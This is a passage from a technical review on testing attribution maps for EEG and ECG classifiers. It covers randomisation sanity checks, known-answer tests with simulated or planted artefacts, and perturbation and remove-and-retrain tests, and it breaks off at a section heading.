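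Single heartbeats are much like single digits, since the tall spike is the most prominent feature of every beat. Maps from trained and untrained networks may both score it highly. One could then adapt Yona and Greenfeld's approach by flattening the T wave, a slower wave after the spike, in half the beats and training the network to detect the change. If the map moves to the T wave, the explanation method responds to training.

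Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give another reason why maps can stay similar after randomisation. Randomising from the output down leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test, and parts of the signal that strongly activate those layers tend to dominate the map even when the layers above are random. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large. By their formula, the chance that the group with smaller activations contributes more under random weights is about 3%. An eye blink can be ten times as large as the EEG around it, so it may stay prominent in the map too.

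The four-point Grad-CAM example shows this. The feature maps were (4, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 2), and the trained weights of 1 and −1 gave a map of (4, 0, 2, 0). Random weights of 0.5 and 0.2 give (2, 0.2, 1, 0.4), which has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the original. With −0.5 and 0.2, the correlation is −0.89. The two correlations average close to zero, although both maps are related to the original. The user should therefore randomise the network several times and report the spread as well as the mean.

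Skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged, also preserve the map. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, an image network with skip connections, the class scores stayed highly correlated with the originals. The maps barely changed either, which is correct because the network still behaved in much the same way. Transformers normally have skip connections too, so this matters for EEG foundation models. Recording the class scores at every stage shows whether the network has changed enough that the map should change too.

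### Noise passes the test

A method that returned random scores would also pass the weight test perfectly, because noise doesn't correlate with anything. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for SSIM and argue that the test unfairly favours plain gradients, because gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the weight test but was substantially better at finding the parts of a photograph that lowered the class score when blurred. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test, not to rank the methods that pass it.

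Researchers can also design a method to pass these tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies Gradient × Input so that the outline of the input disappears when the network is random. This removes a real fault, but the remaining scores could still be wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore lists both randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient.

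Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two changes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT adds slight noise to the input 50 times and averages the resulting maps before comparing them, so that methods gain less from producing noisy maps. It also randomises the layers from the input up, which removes the strong early activations first. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version.

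Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps point by point. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is

(ξ after full randomisation − ξ before) / ξ before.

A positive value counts as a pass, on the assumption that a random network's map should carry less information than a trained network's. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods on this measure, reversing the 2018 result.

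Hedström and colleagues also measured the tests' reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaged over 16 combinations of network, dataset and explanation methods, the original test scored 0.61, and the gains were small, with Smooth MPRT at 0.62 and Efficient MPRT at 0.65. In some settings, Efficient MPRT ranked Grad-CAM slightly below random scores. All the experiments used images, and an EEG user would have to choose the noise level or the number of bins with little guidance. Smooth MPRT seems the more useful of the two for EEG because its result is still a similarity that the user can compare with a ceiling and a floor.

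### A pass on ECG images

Tahsin, Adarbah and Noore (2026), in *X-Beat*, ran a simple version of the weight test on a classifier of ECG images. They used 928 images in four classes: normal, abnormal heartbeat, current heart attack and past heart attack. Their best network, a ResNet-50, was 91.9% accurate. They compared its Grad-CAM maps with those of a ResNet-50 with completely random weights and found a mean correlation of −0.038. The top 20% of each map had an overlap of 0.139 (shared area divided by combined area). Two unrelated selections would share 4% of the image and cover 36% between them, giving 0.111, so the overlap was only slightly above chance.

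Tahsin and colleagues reasonably conclude that learned weights shaped the maps, but the network had not learned all those weights from ECGs. It started with weights trained on ordinary photographs, and the researchers adjusted only the last 35% of its parameters. The maps might differ from a random network's mainly because of what it had learned from photographs. A suitable control would be a pretrained network that has not yet been trained on the new task, which Yona and Greenfeld included in their experiment with photographs. Another would be to retrain the ResNet-50 on shuffled ECG labels.

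*X-Beat* also gives no ceiling or floor, and the mean of −0.038 could hide strong positive and negative correlations that cancel out. Even with those gaps filled, the test could not show that the network uses the heartbeat, because a network that had learned the layout of the page could give the same result. The network's confidence fell by 0.599 when Tahsin and colleagues masked the centre of the image, where most of the waveform is, and by almost as much (0.559) when they masked the borders. They acknowledge that the broader structure of the image may contribute to the predictions.

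## Test on signals with a known answer

A map that passes both randomisation tests can still highlight the wrong part of a recording. Detecting this error requires knowing which part is informative, and nobody knows that for ordinary EEG. In a known-answer test, the experimenter therefore puts the informative feature in the signal, either by simulating the whole recording or by adding the feature to a real one.

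### Simulated EEG

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal ran the most detailed test of this kind on EEG. They used SEREEGA, a toolbox that places small current sources in a model of the head and calculates the voltage each would produce at every electrode. The simulated epochs lasted one second and had 62 channels. In each epoch, one source produced the informative signal, while about 60 others, scattered at random over the brain, produced pink noise, which, like real EEG, is strongest at low frequencies. Each electrode also had its own noise.

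There were three tasks:

- Timing: each epoch contained one brief wave, and there were four classes. The wave was positive at 60 ms, positive at 900 ms, or negative at 500 ms from one of two groups of sources.
- Frequency: each epoch contained a burst of rhythm 400 to 600 ms long, in one of four bands between 3 and 58 Hz.
- Location: the signal came from the left or the right hemisphere, and nothing else differed between the classes.

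The researchers trained a separate CNN for each task at five noise levels. At −3.5 dB the noise has about twice the power of the signal, and at −23 dB about 200 times. The table shows how often the networks were right.

| SNR | Timing | Frequency | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB | 99.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| −12 dB | 95.4% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| −16 dB | 90.2% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| −19 dB | 84.9% | 57.1% | 82.1% |
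| −23 dB | 73.7% | 42.0% | 71.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

For timing and frequency, the researchers measured a map's accuracy as the share of its total score that fell where the informative signal was. Some of the signal reaches every electrode, so for location they instead used the cosine similarity between the map and the signal's true pattern over the scalp. They also randomised the weights and the labels and measured how similar the maps remained.

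### How twelve methods did

The twelve methods included deconvolution, which runs the network in reverse, and FullGrad, which combines the gradient with contributions from the network's bias terms.

| Method | Timing | Frequency | Location | Change under randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Best | Best | Good | Large |
| LRP | Good | Good | Good | Large |
| Gradient × Input | Good | Good | Good | Large |
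| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | Joint best | Large |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Good | Good | Poor | Mixed |
| Plain gradients | Good | Good | Good | Small |
| Guided backpropagation | Good | Good | Poor | Small |
| Deconvolution | Middling | Good | Poor | Small |
| FullGrad | Middling | Good | Good | Small |
| LayerCAM | Good | Poor | Good | Small |
| Score-CAM | Poor | Poor | Joint best | Small |
| Grad-CAM++ | Worst | Poor | Good | Small |

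Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLIFT or LRP for general use. The version of LRP they used is nearly the same calculation as Gradient × Input in a ReLU network, so the high scores of those two methods count as roughly one result.

Grad-CAM did as well under randomisation as it had on photographs. Its timing was poor, as expected from the wide spacing of its map points. It tied with Score-CAM for first place on location, but its accuracy fell faster than that of other methods once the SNR dropped below −19 dB.

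The good result for location may overstate how well Grad-CAM finds the source. Cosine similarity tends to favour smooth maps with no negative values, and the other CAM methods also did well on this measure. Grad-CAM also scores an electrode highly when the network's features are strong there. That is enough to find a single source when there is little noise, but with more noise the strongest features may come from somewhere else, which would fit the rapid decline. Scoring a map of plain signal amplitude the same way would show how much the network contributes.

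Some of the decline at low SNR probably comes from the networks rather than the maps. A network with 42% accuracy often fails to detect the signal, and a faithful map should then not highlight it. The differences between methods are more informative than the decline, since all the methods were applied to the same networks.

The frequency results also call for caution. The maps had no frequency axis, so the test measured whether they found the burst in time, not whether they identified its rhythm. The burst also fills roughly half the epoch, so a map with the same value everywhere would score about 0.5, just below the 0.55 above which the study counted a map as good. In the timing task, a uniform map would score only 0.05 to 0.1, so a high score there is much stronger evidence that a map found the right part of the signal.

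Plain gradients were unusual because their maps often highlighted the signal but looked much the same after the researchers randomised the weights or labels. This may be partly because Captum, the software behind several of the maps, returns absolute gradients by default, and samples near the edge of an epoch tend to have small gradients in any network of this design. Without signs, that shared pattern could make unrelated maps correlate. Whatever the cause, a plain-gradient map that highlights the right place is weak evidence that the network learned to use that part of the recording.

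### What the simulation leaves out

All the networks were CNNs of one design, and the simulated noise contained no blinks, muscle activity or artifacts from loose electrodes. The study tested neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients, although some later papers cite it as having tested Integrated Gradients. The mistake probably comes from a caption that expands "IxG" as "integrated gradient", although the text and formula show that it means Gradient × Input.

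The 62 electrodes also help the network, which can combine channels to cancel noise. A single-channel network would probably be less accurate at the same SNR, and it would have no location task. The test would be easy to replicate with one or two channels by keeping only those channels of the SEREEGA output, but published examples are hard to find.

The closest successor is *EEG-PRISM*, which also used SEREEGA and included Integrated Gradients, but it tested foundation models and judged the maps after converting them to frequencies and brain sources. *Beyond Reconstruction* uses a different kind of known answer. It studies networks that clean EEG, and compares the explanation with the energy of the signal that the network should remove. A map that only follows amplitude could score well on this test, because artefacts are often larger than the EEG around them.

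For LIME, the nearest equivalent is still the work of Schröder and colleagues on artificial sine waves.

### Plant a shortcut in real recordings

Planting a feature in real recordings keeps the noise realistic and takes less work than building a simulation. Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) describe a good way to do this in *Mixed Signals*, although they were studying whether language models can repair networks and did not test attribution maps. They added an artefact to 98% of the ECGs from patients with a heart attack and to 2% of the other ECGs, then trained a network to detect heart attacks. The artefact was mains hum, a calibration pulse at the start of the recording, or a filter that removed frequencies above about 20 Hz.

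A simpler version for EEG uses labels that mean nothing, so that the planted feature is the only thing worth learning:

1. Label each person's epochs A or B at random.
2. Add the artefact to 98% of the A epochs and 2% of the B epochs, at a different moment in each.
3. Train the classifier, and test it on new people with and without the artefact.
4. If it relies on the artefact, compute maps and measure how much of their score falls on it.
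5. Repeat with a control network, trained on epochs in which the artefact is equally common in A and B.

If each person's data includes examples of both classes, the network can't predict the label by recognising the person and ignoring the artefact. *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?* (2024) describes how identity becomes a shortcut when each person belongs to only one class.

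The artefact has to survive preprocessing. A 40 Hz low-pass filter removes mains hum, and rescaling every epoch to the same variance removes a change of gain, so it's safest to add the artefact after these steps. The artefact also has to suit the kind of map being tested. If hum or a gain change lasts for the whole epoch, there is no particular interval that a map over time should highlight. Limiting the artefact to two seconds solves this, and varying its position between epochs prevents a map that always peaks mid-epoch from passing the test by chance.

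#### Confirm that the model uses it

A network that relies entirely on the artefact will correctly classify 98% of new epochs prepared in the same way, and about 50% of epochs without the artefact. If accuracy on the epochs prepared in the same way is much below 98%, the network has only partly learned the artefact, and a map that doesn't highlight it may be correct.

When the labels are real, accuracy alone is harder to interpret, because the network may also use signs of disease. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used a more direct measure, the spurious score, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added the planted feature to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the feature's class. The score is the proportion of these images that switched to that class. They counted a network as relying on the feature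 if the score was above 0.85, and as ignoring it if the score was below 0.1.

Varam and colleagues checked their networks in a similar way. The hum alone could flip 81% of heart-attack decisions, the calibration pulse 91% and the filter 75%. They also required each network to do clearly worse than one trained without the shortcut when both were tested on new ECGs where the artefact appeared at random.

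#### Score the map and look for false alarms

The share of a map's total score that falls on the hum should be compared with chance. Two seconds of hum in one of two channels take up 1/30 of a 30-second epoch, so a uniform map would put 3.3% of its score there. A map that puts 20% there scores six times the chance level. For a Grad-CAM map with no channel axis, the chance level is 2/30, or 6.7%, and the target region should be wider to allow for the receptive field. With LIME, replacement segments have to come from recordings without the artefact, or they will reintroduce it.

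The control network shows whether the map highlights the artefact even when the model does not use it. Adebayo and colleagues ran this comparison with a small hospital tag pasted onto hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) between each map and an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Images | Network | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
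|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Uses tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand | Ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Uses tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee | Ignores tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Uses tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation found the tag best, but it also strongly highlighted the tag when the network didn't use it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag better for the network that didn't use it than for the one that did. Testing only the networks that used the tag would have made these methods look far more reliable than they were. The study did not include LIME or Grad-CAM, and SSIM is a flawed measure, but tests on biosignals equally need a control network that doesn't use the known signal. A burst of hum is conspicuous in an EEG, so a map may mark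 it even if the network doesn't use it.

#### Blinks

A blink is a more realistic shortcut than hum, since patients and healthy people may well blink at different rates. The user can record blinks separately and add them to the EEG, strongest in the frontal channels and weaker at electrodes further back. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal mention earlier work by their group in which a network learned from artefacts left in the EEG.

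A University of Houston thesis, *Developing Explainable Deep Learning Models Using EEG for Brain Machine Interface Systems*, found that CNN decoding changed significantly when blinks occurred in at least half of the trials, whether or not they favoured one class. A change in accuracy after adding blinks therefore does not show that the network uses them as a shortcut, because they may be masking the brain signal. The control network accounts for this masking if it gets the same total number of blinks, spread evenly over the classes.

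### Check which part of the feature the model uses

The main mistake in these tests is to assume that the model uses the whole planted feature and nothing else. The experimenter knows where the feature is, but not what the network uses to classify the signal. Suppose a blink appears at four frontal electrodes, with the largest deflection at Fp1. A network can detect the blink from Fp1 alone, and if it does, a faithful map would highlight only that electrode. Scoring the map against all four electrodes would wrongly lower its score.

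If a two-second hum starts and stops abruptly, the network may respond to the jumps at either end, and an accurate map would then show two narrow peaks with a gap between them. Fading the hum in and out reduces the jumps. A calibration pulse has a rising edge, a flat top and a falling edge, and the network might recognize the pulse from any one of them.

Some scoring methods lower a map's score for covering only part of the planted area. Cosine similarity does, because it measures the match to the whole pattern, whereas the share of the map's score that falls inside the planted area is unaffected. This is another reason for caution about the location results from the simulation. The correct answer there was the source's entire scalp pattern, but a network could tell left from right with a few electrodes on each side.

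To find out which part of a feature the model uses, the user can present the parts separately, such as the blink at one electrode at a time, the first half of the hum, or just the hum's edges. If the blink at Fp1 alone produces the same decision as the full blink, and the other three electrodes produce no change, Fp1 is the known answer for that network. This takes a few extra classifier runs and no retraining.

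#### A missing feature is evidence too

In the design above, an epoch without hum is almost certainly class B. The network can classify it correctly because the hum is absent, but an absence has no location in the signal for a map to highlight. The maps to score are therefore those for class A, on epochs that contain the hum. Varam and colleagues kept only networks that did not regain most of their lost performance when the artefact was deleted. Such a network might treat the absence of hum as a sign of a healthy heart, or might have learned too little about the heart to classify signals well without the hum.

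In *What does my network learn?*, Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025) trained two CNNs to decide whether half a second of real EEG came from before or after a tone. The epochs from before the tone contain no response to it, so there should be nothing to find. Plain gradients still produced maps for these epochs that were much like those for epochs after the tone, only slightly weaker. The Grad-CAM maps were faint and diffuse.

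Grad-CAM and plain gradients measure different things, so this result doesn't show that Grad-CAM was right and plain gradients were wrong. Adding a wave at the time of the usual response would change the decision, and a gradient should reflect that. The probabilities of the two classes add up to 1, so the gradient for "before" is the exact negative of the gradient for "after" and has the same size at every sample. Only Grad-CAM comes close to showing what in this epoch supports the decision.

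#### Rules that combine features

A planted hum tests the easy case, in which one feature decides the class. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested harder cases in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, using small images that contained a letter, a large box and a small box in various combinations. The label depended on a single box in one task and on the presence of both boxes in another. In others, the small box determined whether the label depended on the letter or the large box. They tested each network on new images of every combination to confirm that it had learned the intended rule rather than a similar one.

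When one object decided the label, most methods put more than half of their score on it on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. All methods got worse when the rule involved several objects. Grad-CAM had been decent on the simple rules but was among the methods that dropped the most. Only one version of LRP succeeded for every combination, and only on one of the harder rules. Irrelevant objects also drew some of the score away from the relevant one, even under the simple rules.

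An EEG version could add hum and a blink independently and make the label depend on both. Testing the classifier on all four combinations in new people would show whether it learned the rule. Sleep stages usually depend on several features at once, so a method that finds lone bursts of hum could still explain a sleep classifier poorly. Even with a simple rule, it's worth adding a decoy, such as a muscle burst that is equally common in both classes, to see whether the map splits its score between the decoy and the real feature.

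### A shortcut that was already there

Some datasets already contain a shortcut that researchers can include or exclude. In motor imagery experiments, people imagine moving their left or right hand, and an arrow on a screen tells them which. The brain's response to the arrow can reveal which hand was indicated before any imagined movement begins. Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, trained two networks: DeepConvNet, a CNN by Schirrmeister and colleagues, and the foundation model REVE. They trained each on epochs that began when the arrow appeared, and again on epochs of the same length that began half a second later.

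Including the arrow's onset raised accuracy in two datasets, with 85 and 54 people. The gains were 12.6 and 5.4 percentage points for DeepConvNet, and 8.9 and 5.3 for REVE. A conventional classifier based on average power between 8 and 30 Hz did not improve. Average power contains no information about timing, and the classifier's filter removes most of the slow response to the arrow.

The maps also suggested that the network relied on the arrow. For DeepConvNet on the larger dataset, plain-gradient scores peaked 0.19 seconds after the arrow appeared, at about six times the level of a uniform map. Electrodes P3 and P4, towards the back of the head, received 18.2% and 12.0% of the total, compared with 3.7% each if all 27 electrodes had equal shares. With the later epochs, the scores were more spread out over time and were highest at C3 and C4, above the areas that control hand movement. Integrated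 Gradients and DeepLIFT gave similar maps.

Trocellier and colleagues also compared the average EEG after left and right arrows without using a network, which makes this close to a known-answer test. In the larger dataset, the responses differed most at about 0.2 seconds, which agrees well with the map. In the smaller one, they differed most at about 0.1 seconds, but REVE's map peaked between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. REVE's maps also had peaks about one second apart, probably because REVE processes EEG in one-second pieces. These peaks could easily be mistaken for a brain rhythm.

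The researchers then removed P3, P4 and the electrode between them and retrained DeepConvNet. Including the arrow still raised accuracy, from 75.1% to 84.3%. Volume conduction had presumably carried the response to other electrodes, so the map showed a real shortcut but not every channel that contained it. Starting the epoch later was the only remedy that worked. The researchers did not test LIME or Grad-CAM, but the datasets would suit such a test well.

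### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

In all these tests, the person reading the map knows what to look for. A user who doesn't may only see maps of epochs that lack the shortcut, or may see the shortcut highlighted and not recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods they tested did not reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, the methods worked poorly even if the user knew about it. In biosignals, the 20 Hz filter is roughly comparable to blur, since it changes the whole trace slightly and leaves no mark at any one moment.

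They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people knew that there might be a shortcut. The only group that rejected the classifier had been warned about shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures a network's response to a concept the user chooses in advance.

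*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from networks that rely on a shortcut with explanations from networks that don't. This helps rank explanation methods, but someone with a single trained network has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

Experimenting on the network may work better than looking at maps. Varam and colleagues gave three language models the ECG networks with planted shortcuts and sample recordings, and let them run each network a limited number of times on signals of their choice. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 identified all three artefacts, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash identified all but the filter. None reported an artefact for a network that had no shortcut. These results come from one run per case, and the prompt gave a substantial hint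 by stating that the network did worse at a second hospital, especially on heart attacks, and that any reliance on something that didn't come from the heart was a defect. A user with data from only one hospital might not know there was a problem to look for.

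## Remove the highlighted signal and measure the change

A known-answer test needs a planted feature and usually a network trained on it, but a perturbation test needs only the classifier and recordings that the map explains. To test whether the classifier uses the highest-scoring parts of the signal, the user alters them and checks whether the output changes more than it does after altering other parts.

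### Two curves and the degradation score

The user ranks the segments of an epoch by their scores and replaces the top one, then the top two, and so on. After each step, the user runs the classifier again and records the probability of the class that the map explains. The user then restores the original epoch and repeats the process from the bottom of the ranking. If the map is faithful, the probability falls quickly when the most relevant segments are replaced first and slowly when the least relevant are replaced first.

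Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, measure the gap between the two curves with the degradation score,

DS = (1/m) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ),

where m is the number of steps, Mᵢ is the probability after i steps with the most relevant first, and Lᵢ is the same with the least relevant first. The score runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that the order made no difference, and a negative score means that the low-ranked parts mattered more.

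In this invented example, a sleep epoch has ten segments, and the classifier initially gives stage N2 a probability of 0.90. The test removes segments until half are gone.

| Segments replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Random order | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Most relevant first | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

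The degradation score is 0.77 − 0.34 = 0.43. This is high compared with 0.33, the best average that Baer and colleagues found for any method on their four datasets. The score is the sum of two differences from the random curve. Replacing the top segments lowered the probability by 0.23 more than replacing random ones, and replacing the bottom segments lowered it by 0.20 less.

A random ranking has an expected score of zero because its reverse is also random, but any single random ranking can score well above or below zero. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used 100 random orders per image, which also shows how large a score chance alone can produce. *Beyond Reconstruction* averages only three random deletions, subtracts the result from the effect of deleting the top-ranked samples, and sets negative differences to zero. A useless map would then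 get a positive average, because negative differences no longer cancel positive ones.

Both curves are worth checking, as well as the gap between them. In image experiments by Tomsett and colleagues, the methods that did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first did worst when the least relevant were removed first. This was partly because SHAP and Gradient × Input give negative scores to evidence against the class, so that evidence is removed first in the second curve. Removing it should raise the class probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. On images with a confidence of 80% or less, both methods beat random order again.

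Grad-CAM's ReLU sets many positions to exactly zero, so their order at the bottom of the ranking is undefined. The user can rank positions by their sums from before the ReLU, or repeat the test several times with the ties broken at random.

An insertion test works in reverse, starting with an empty signal and restoring the most relevant parts first. *Cortical-SSM* (2025), a study of imagined movement, used both tests on 100 EEG samples from each of two datasets. Its maps beat a random baseline, and it concludes that the highlighted features are "causally relevant" to the predictions. That is a fair conclusion about the average, but it doesn't establish that any particular map is reliable. Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistently their tests ranked the explanation methods from image to image. The highest value was 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

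### The classifier has never seen such signals

As in LIME, replacing part of a signal produces an input unlike anything in the training data, and this alone can lower accuracy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on photographs with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed was still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

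A random baseline only partly solves this, because gaps in different places can differ from the training data in different ways. If a map highlights a single block of 300 samples in a 3,000-sample epoch, replacing the block creates two edges, whereas replacing 300 isolated samples can create up to 600. Replacing the samples highlighted by a noisy map could therefore change the output more than replacing those highlighted by a smooth one, just because it cuts the signal into more pieces.

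### Retraining after removal

To fix this problem, Hooker and colleagues propose a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels, train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. They trained five networks for each setting and compared the results with those from a random ranking. On three large image datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, did much better.

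ROAR measures accuracy on retrained networks, not on the network that the maps explain. If EEG channels C3 and C4 show the same spindle and the original classifier uses only C3, a correct map highlights C3. When ROAR deletes C3, the retrained classifier learns to use C4 and the accuracy stays the same, so the map looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the redundancy. They suggest removing increasing fractions of the input until no copy of the information remains.

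In one example, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs, four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative inputs at the top. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12 without retraining the model. When they retrained it, accuracy held until they began removing the informative inputs. They count this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 inputs also contained a shared distractor, so the 12 uninformative ones were suppressors, and the original model did use them. ROAR correctly showed that the data could be classified without those inputs, but it didn't show whether the original model used them.

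ROAR can also leak the label. Suppose maps for class A highlight the first second of each epoch and maps for class B highlight the last. Once zeros replace the highlighted parts, a retrained classifier can predict the class from the position of the zeros. Accuracy then stays high, so even an excellent map fails the test. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that in an image dataset the shape of the removed area alone carried almost as much information about the class as the whole altered image.

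ROAR also gives blurred maps a persistent, unearned advantage, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better under ROAR than two competing methods. The paper suggests that the smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps may be the reason, and smoothing one competitor's maps brought that method to about the same level. A good ROAR result for Grad-CAM on EEG would need to be checked against smoothed maps from competing methods.

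*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to the EEGs of 88 people, with and without autism, who were looking at emotional faces. It averaged the maps over each group and over all four emotions, so the removed area could not reveal the emotion, but the test applies only to the average map. The results were inconsistent: SmoothGrad differed from the random baselines when 70% or 90% of the data was removed, and SmoothGrad-Squared only at 20%. The paper's discussion recommends SmoothGrad-Squared, but its conclusion names three other methods as the more reliable ones.

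### Training with random corruption

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, avoided retraining by including noise in the classifier's initial training. They replaced a random 0 to 80% of each training signal with noise, in blocks of one to seven time steps, and then used the same kind of noise in the perturbation test.

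They tested six methods on three types of network: a CNN, a transformer, and a Bi-LSTM, which reads the signal step by step in both directions. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use one reference signal, while DeepLIFT SHAP and Gradient SHAP average over many. Shapley value sampling estimates each value's contribution by adding the values in random orders. They did not test LIME or Grad-CAM. The method most similar to LIME was KernelSHAP, which also blanks out random parts of the input and fits a weighted linear surrogate.

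The synthetic signals had six rows of 500 time steps. Two rows contained a short burst of a sine wave, and the class depended on whether the two frequencies added up to more than 60. Square waves in some of the other rows were decoys. The ECG dataset had 6,877 recordings, each reduced to one average heartbeat per lead. The task was to detect right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction.

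For each method, Turbé and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring values first and calculated the relative drop in the class probability, (S − S′)/S, where S and S′ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. The table gives the area under the curve of this drop, and higher values are better.

| Method | Synthetic: Bi-LSTM | CNN | Transformer | ECG: Bi-LSTM | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
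| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
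| Random ranking | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

KernelSHAP was below random in four of the six columns and barely above it in the other two. This is a bad sign for LIME, which also fits a linear surrogate. But the problem is probably the estimation rather than the linear surrogate, because Shapley value sampling estimates the same quantity as KernelSHAP and was the best method overall. Each synthetic signal has 3,000 values, and a surrogate needs an enormous number of altered copies to estimate 3,000 coefficients. LIME with 30 segments has to estimate only 30, which is much easier. Nobody seems to have compared the two, though it would take little effort.

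Turbé and colleagues also tested whether scores are proportional to their effect on the classifier. If the highlighted values account for half of the total positive score, replacing them should produce half of the total drop. None of the six methods followed this rule. The scores worked as a ranking, so a segment with a score of 0.2 matters more than one with 0.1, but not necessarily twice as much.

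The main drawback is that the user has to train the classifier this way from the start. A published model would have to be retrained before testing, which would make it a different model. Training with gaps may also teach a network to rely on more of the signal. And the training only partly prepares the network for the test. A block of seven steps lasts 70 ms at 100 samples per second, so random corruption will hardly ever erase a whole one-second spindle, whereas the test will erase one if the map correctly highlights it.

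### More realistic replacements

With an existing classifier, the remaining option is to replace the removed signal with values that resemble real data. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* fills in missing pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) argues that this method depends on properties of images and is unsuitable for other data. In EEG, interpolating across a two-second gap would produce little more than a noisy straight line. Interpolating a channel from surrounding electrodes looks far more natural, but because of volume conduction it may also restore the evidence the test was meant to remove.

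*EEG-Xplain* replaces channels with their mean and stretches of time with random noise of the same mean and variance. This noise has a different frequency spectrum from real EEG. At 100 samples per second, about 40% of its power lies above 30 Hz, where real EEG has little. Any single choice of replacement can mislead, as with the replacement values inside LIME.

How the signal is removed can decide the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested explanation maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, using the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. When they replaced patches with an extreme dark value, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as a random ranking (0.355). When they instead left the patches out of the transformer's self-attention, so nothing had to replace them, Grad-CAM scored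 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. Leaving patches out should also work for EEG transformers, at the resolution of one patch.

### Scores that depend on the class

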